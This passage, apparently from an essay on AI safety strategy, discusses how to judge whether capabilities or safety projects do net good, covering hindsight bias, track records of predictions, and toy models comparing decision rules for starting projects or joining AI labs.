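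Marks advises people considering a job at an AI company to discuss it with someone who doesn't work at one. Staff may pick out favourable evidence or exaggerate how much good the newcomer would do. The same advice applies to people considering a capability project.

Critics should also ignore a project's reputation. Ren and colleagues complain that people often treat work as safety research because a safety team did it, even if it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from ordinary capabilities research. A critic could read the proposal with the researchers' names and every mention of safety removed, then say what the project appears to be for.

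Researchers can also ask themselves, as Marks does, whether they would be glad for every AI developer to have their results. Someone who answers no may mainly be helping their employer, or may have a good reason to withhold the results, such as a danger of misuse. They should therefore explain their answer instead of treating it as proof that the work is bad.

Answering yes proves even less, because a person who thinks all AI progress is good would give everyone a dangerous method. Marks points out that Christiano published his work on RLHF, but people still disagree about whether that work did more good than harm. The question can reveal favouritism towards one company, but not whether a project does more good than harm overall.

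Another check is to count how far the project is from the problem it is meant to help solve. Ngo suggests three types of work:

- Type 1 aims directly at the hard parts of alignment.
- Type 2 aims to produce more type 1 work.
- Type 3 aims to produce more type 2 work.

A theory of how to tell when a superhuman AI is lying would be type 1. Software that helped people develop such theories would be type 2, and a larger language model for writing that software would be type 3. Ngo admits that this classification is blunt, but thinks it is better than anything the field used.

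The argument becomes more useful if someone later checks whether the promised help with safety arrived. If the argument was used to justify releasing software, for example, an outsider could look two years later at who is using it. If 29 of the 30 groups using it are building products, its main effect has been on products, whatever its makers intended.

People will disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Nate Soares once said his institute's research was guided by asking what we still couldn't solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". For instance, if nobody would know how to give an AI a safe goal even with unlimited computing power, then adding computing power won't solve that part. Counting steps may also be unfair to research that starts from curiosity. Ngo admires people who just want to explain something odd, as Darwin did with birds and beetles. Such people may not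 know which problem their work will eventually help with.

### Why hindsight misleads

A correct prediction can make people trust a strategy that doesn't follow from it. Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would improve more gradually than Yudkowsky expected, and Ngo thinks Christiano has turned out to be right. Ngo also thinks people took this success as evidence that OpenAI's research and overall strategy were good, but being right about how gradually AI improves doesn't show that OpenAI should build it.

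People who remember a prediction only vaguely may give too much credit to the person who made it. Amodei and Jan Leike did well to expect rapid progress when few of their colleagues did, but according to Ngo, they also expected AGI to have arrived by now. Someone who remembered only their optimism about progress would miss the second prediction.

Good results are weak evidence of good judgement when luck plays a large part. Suppose a wise strategy has a 70 per cent chance of a good result and a foolish one has a 50 per cent chance. If you start out thinking a strategy is equally likely to be wise or foolish, one good result should make you only 58 per cent confident that it was wise. Five independent good results in a row would raise that to 84 per cent. The development of AI has happened only once, so nobody can repeat it to see whether the same strategy still works.

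Histories of AI miss much of the restraint people showed, because ideas that people kept quiet leave few traces. Even a complete history would not show what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, and one of Ngo's readers thinks this may have been among the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety. If Anthropic had released it, Claude might have become the chatbot everyone knew, and politicians might have listened more to Anthropic and less to OpenAI. Another reader wishes that had happened. Neither reader will ever be able to check how that history would have gone, however detailed their description of it.

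People also choose different comparisons. One commenter thought critics should say the safety community made things worse only if the world would have been better off had the community done nothing. Someone else compared the community's record with what it could have done instead, such as putting more of the people who now work on Anthropic's models into safety research. The community could have done more good than harm but much less good than was possible. A project's record should state which comparison it uses.

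A researcher's track record is more informative when it includes many predictions. If a researcher has made 20 separate claims about rivals and release dates, and gave each an 80 per cent chance, about 16 should come true. If only nine do, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and others should trust that researcher's next claim less. Such a record shows whose predictions about these projects deserve to be taken seriously, though not whether any one project was good for the world.

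### Three rules and the mistakes they make

People still have to decide which projects to start. They could judge each case on its merits. They could refuse all capabilities work unless the evidence for an exception is unusually strong, which is close to the fixed rules Buterin recommends. Or they could follow Ngo's advice and choose as if they were deciding for everyone in their position.

To compare these rules, suppose 100 teams each propose a project that would do either 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm. If each team judges for itself, 80 per cent of the good projects and 40 per cent of the harmful ones go ahead. If teams refuse unless they have strong evidence, 30 per cent of the good projects and 5 per cent of the harmful ones go ahead. If they choose for everyone, they all go ahead when they think most of the projects are good and all refuse otherwise. The table shows the total effect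 of each rule.

| Rule | If 20 projects are good | If 60 projects are good |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each case | −16 | +32 |
| Refuse without strong evidence | +2 | +16 |
| Choose for everyone, after guessing correctly whether most projects are good | 0 | +20 |
| Choose for everyone, after guessing wrongly | −60 | 0 |

Judging each case works best if most projects are good, but it lets through many harmful ones that sound convincing. Refusing by default prevents most of that harm but also blocks most of the good projects, and hardly anyone will notice the loss. Choosing for everyone is risky because a wrong choice leads every team to make the same mistake.

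However, the table treats each project's effect as separate, whereas Ngo's rule is meant for cases where small effects add up, as when several companies start racing because each expects the others to.

Ngo also thinks underestimating your influence is worse than overestimating it, because when you underestimate it, your choices matter more than you realise. He would rather people applied the rule too often than too rarely, even if they miss some opportunities, because that would make them easier to trust. One critic thinks people's decisions are much less connected than Ngo supposes, so considering the effects of your own choice is usually good enough.

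The rule can also favour joining a laboratory, since a general refusal would leave AI to people who don't fear it. Part of the problem is treating the choice as all or nothing. Imagine 200 worried researchers who could join a laboratory. The first ten to join would each do 3 units of good by making their colleagues more careful, and the rest would add no further good. Each researcher who joined would also do half a unit of harm by speeding up the laboratory's work. If all 200 joined, the total would be 30 − 100 = −70. If only ten joined, it would be 30 − 5 = +25, which is also better than the zero if nobody joined.

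Someone who chooses for everyone should therefore ask how many people ought to join and which ones. If Marks is right that one more safety-minded capabilities researcher would have little influence at Anthropic, the company may already have passed the equivalent of ten. But all 200 researchers may believe they belong among the ten. They could agree beforehand on a condition, such as joining only if the company lets them criticise it in public, which would make it harder for the other 190 to make an exception for themselves.
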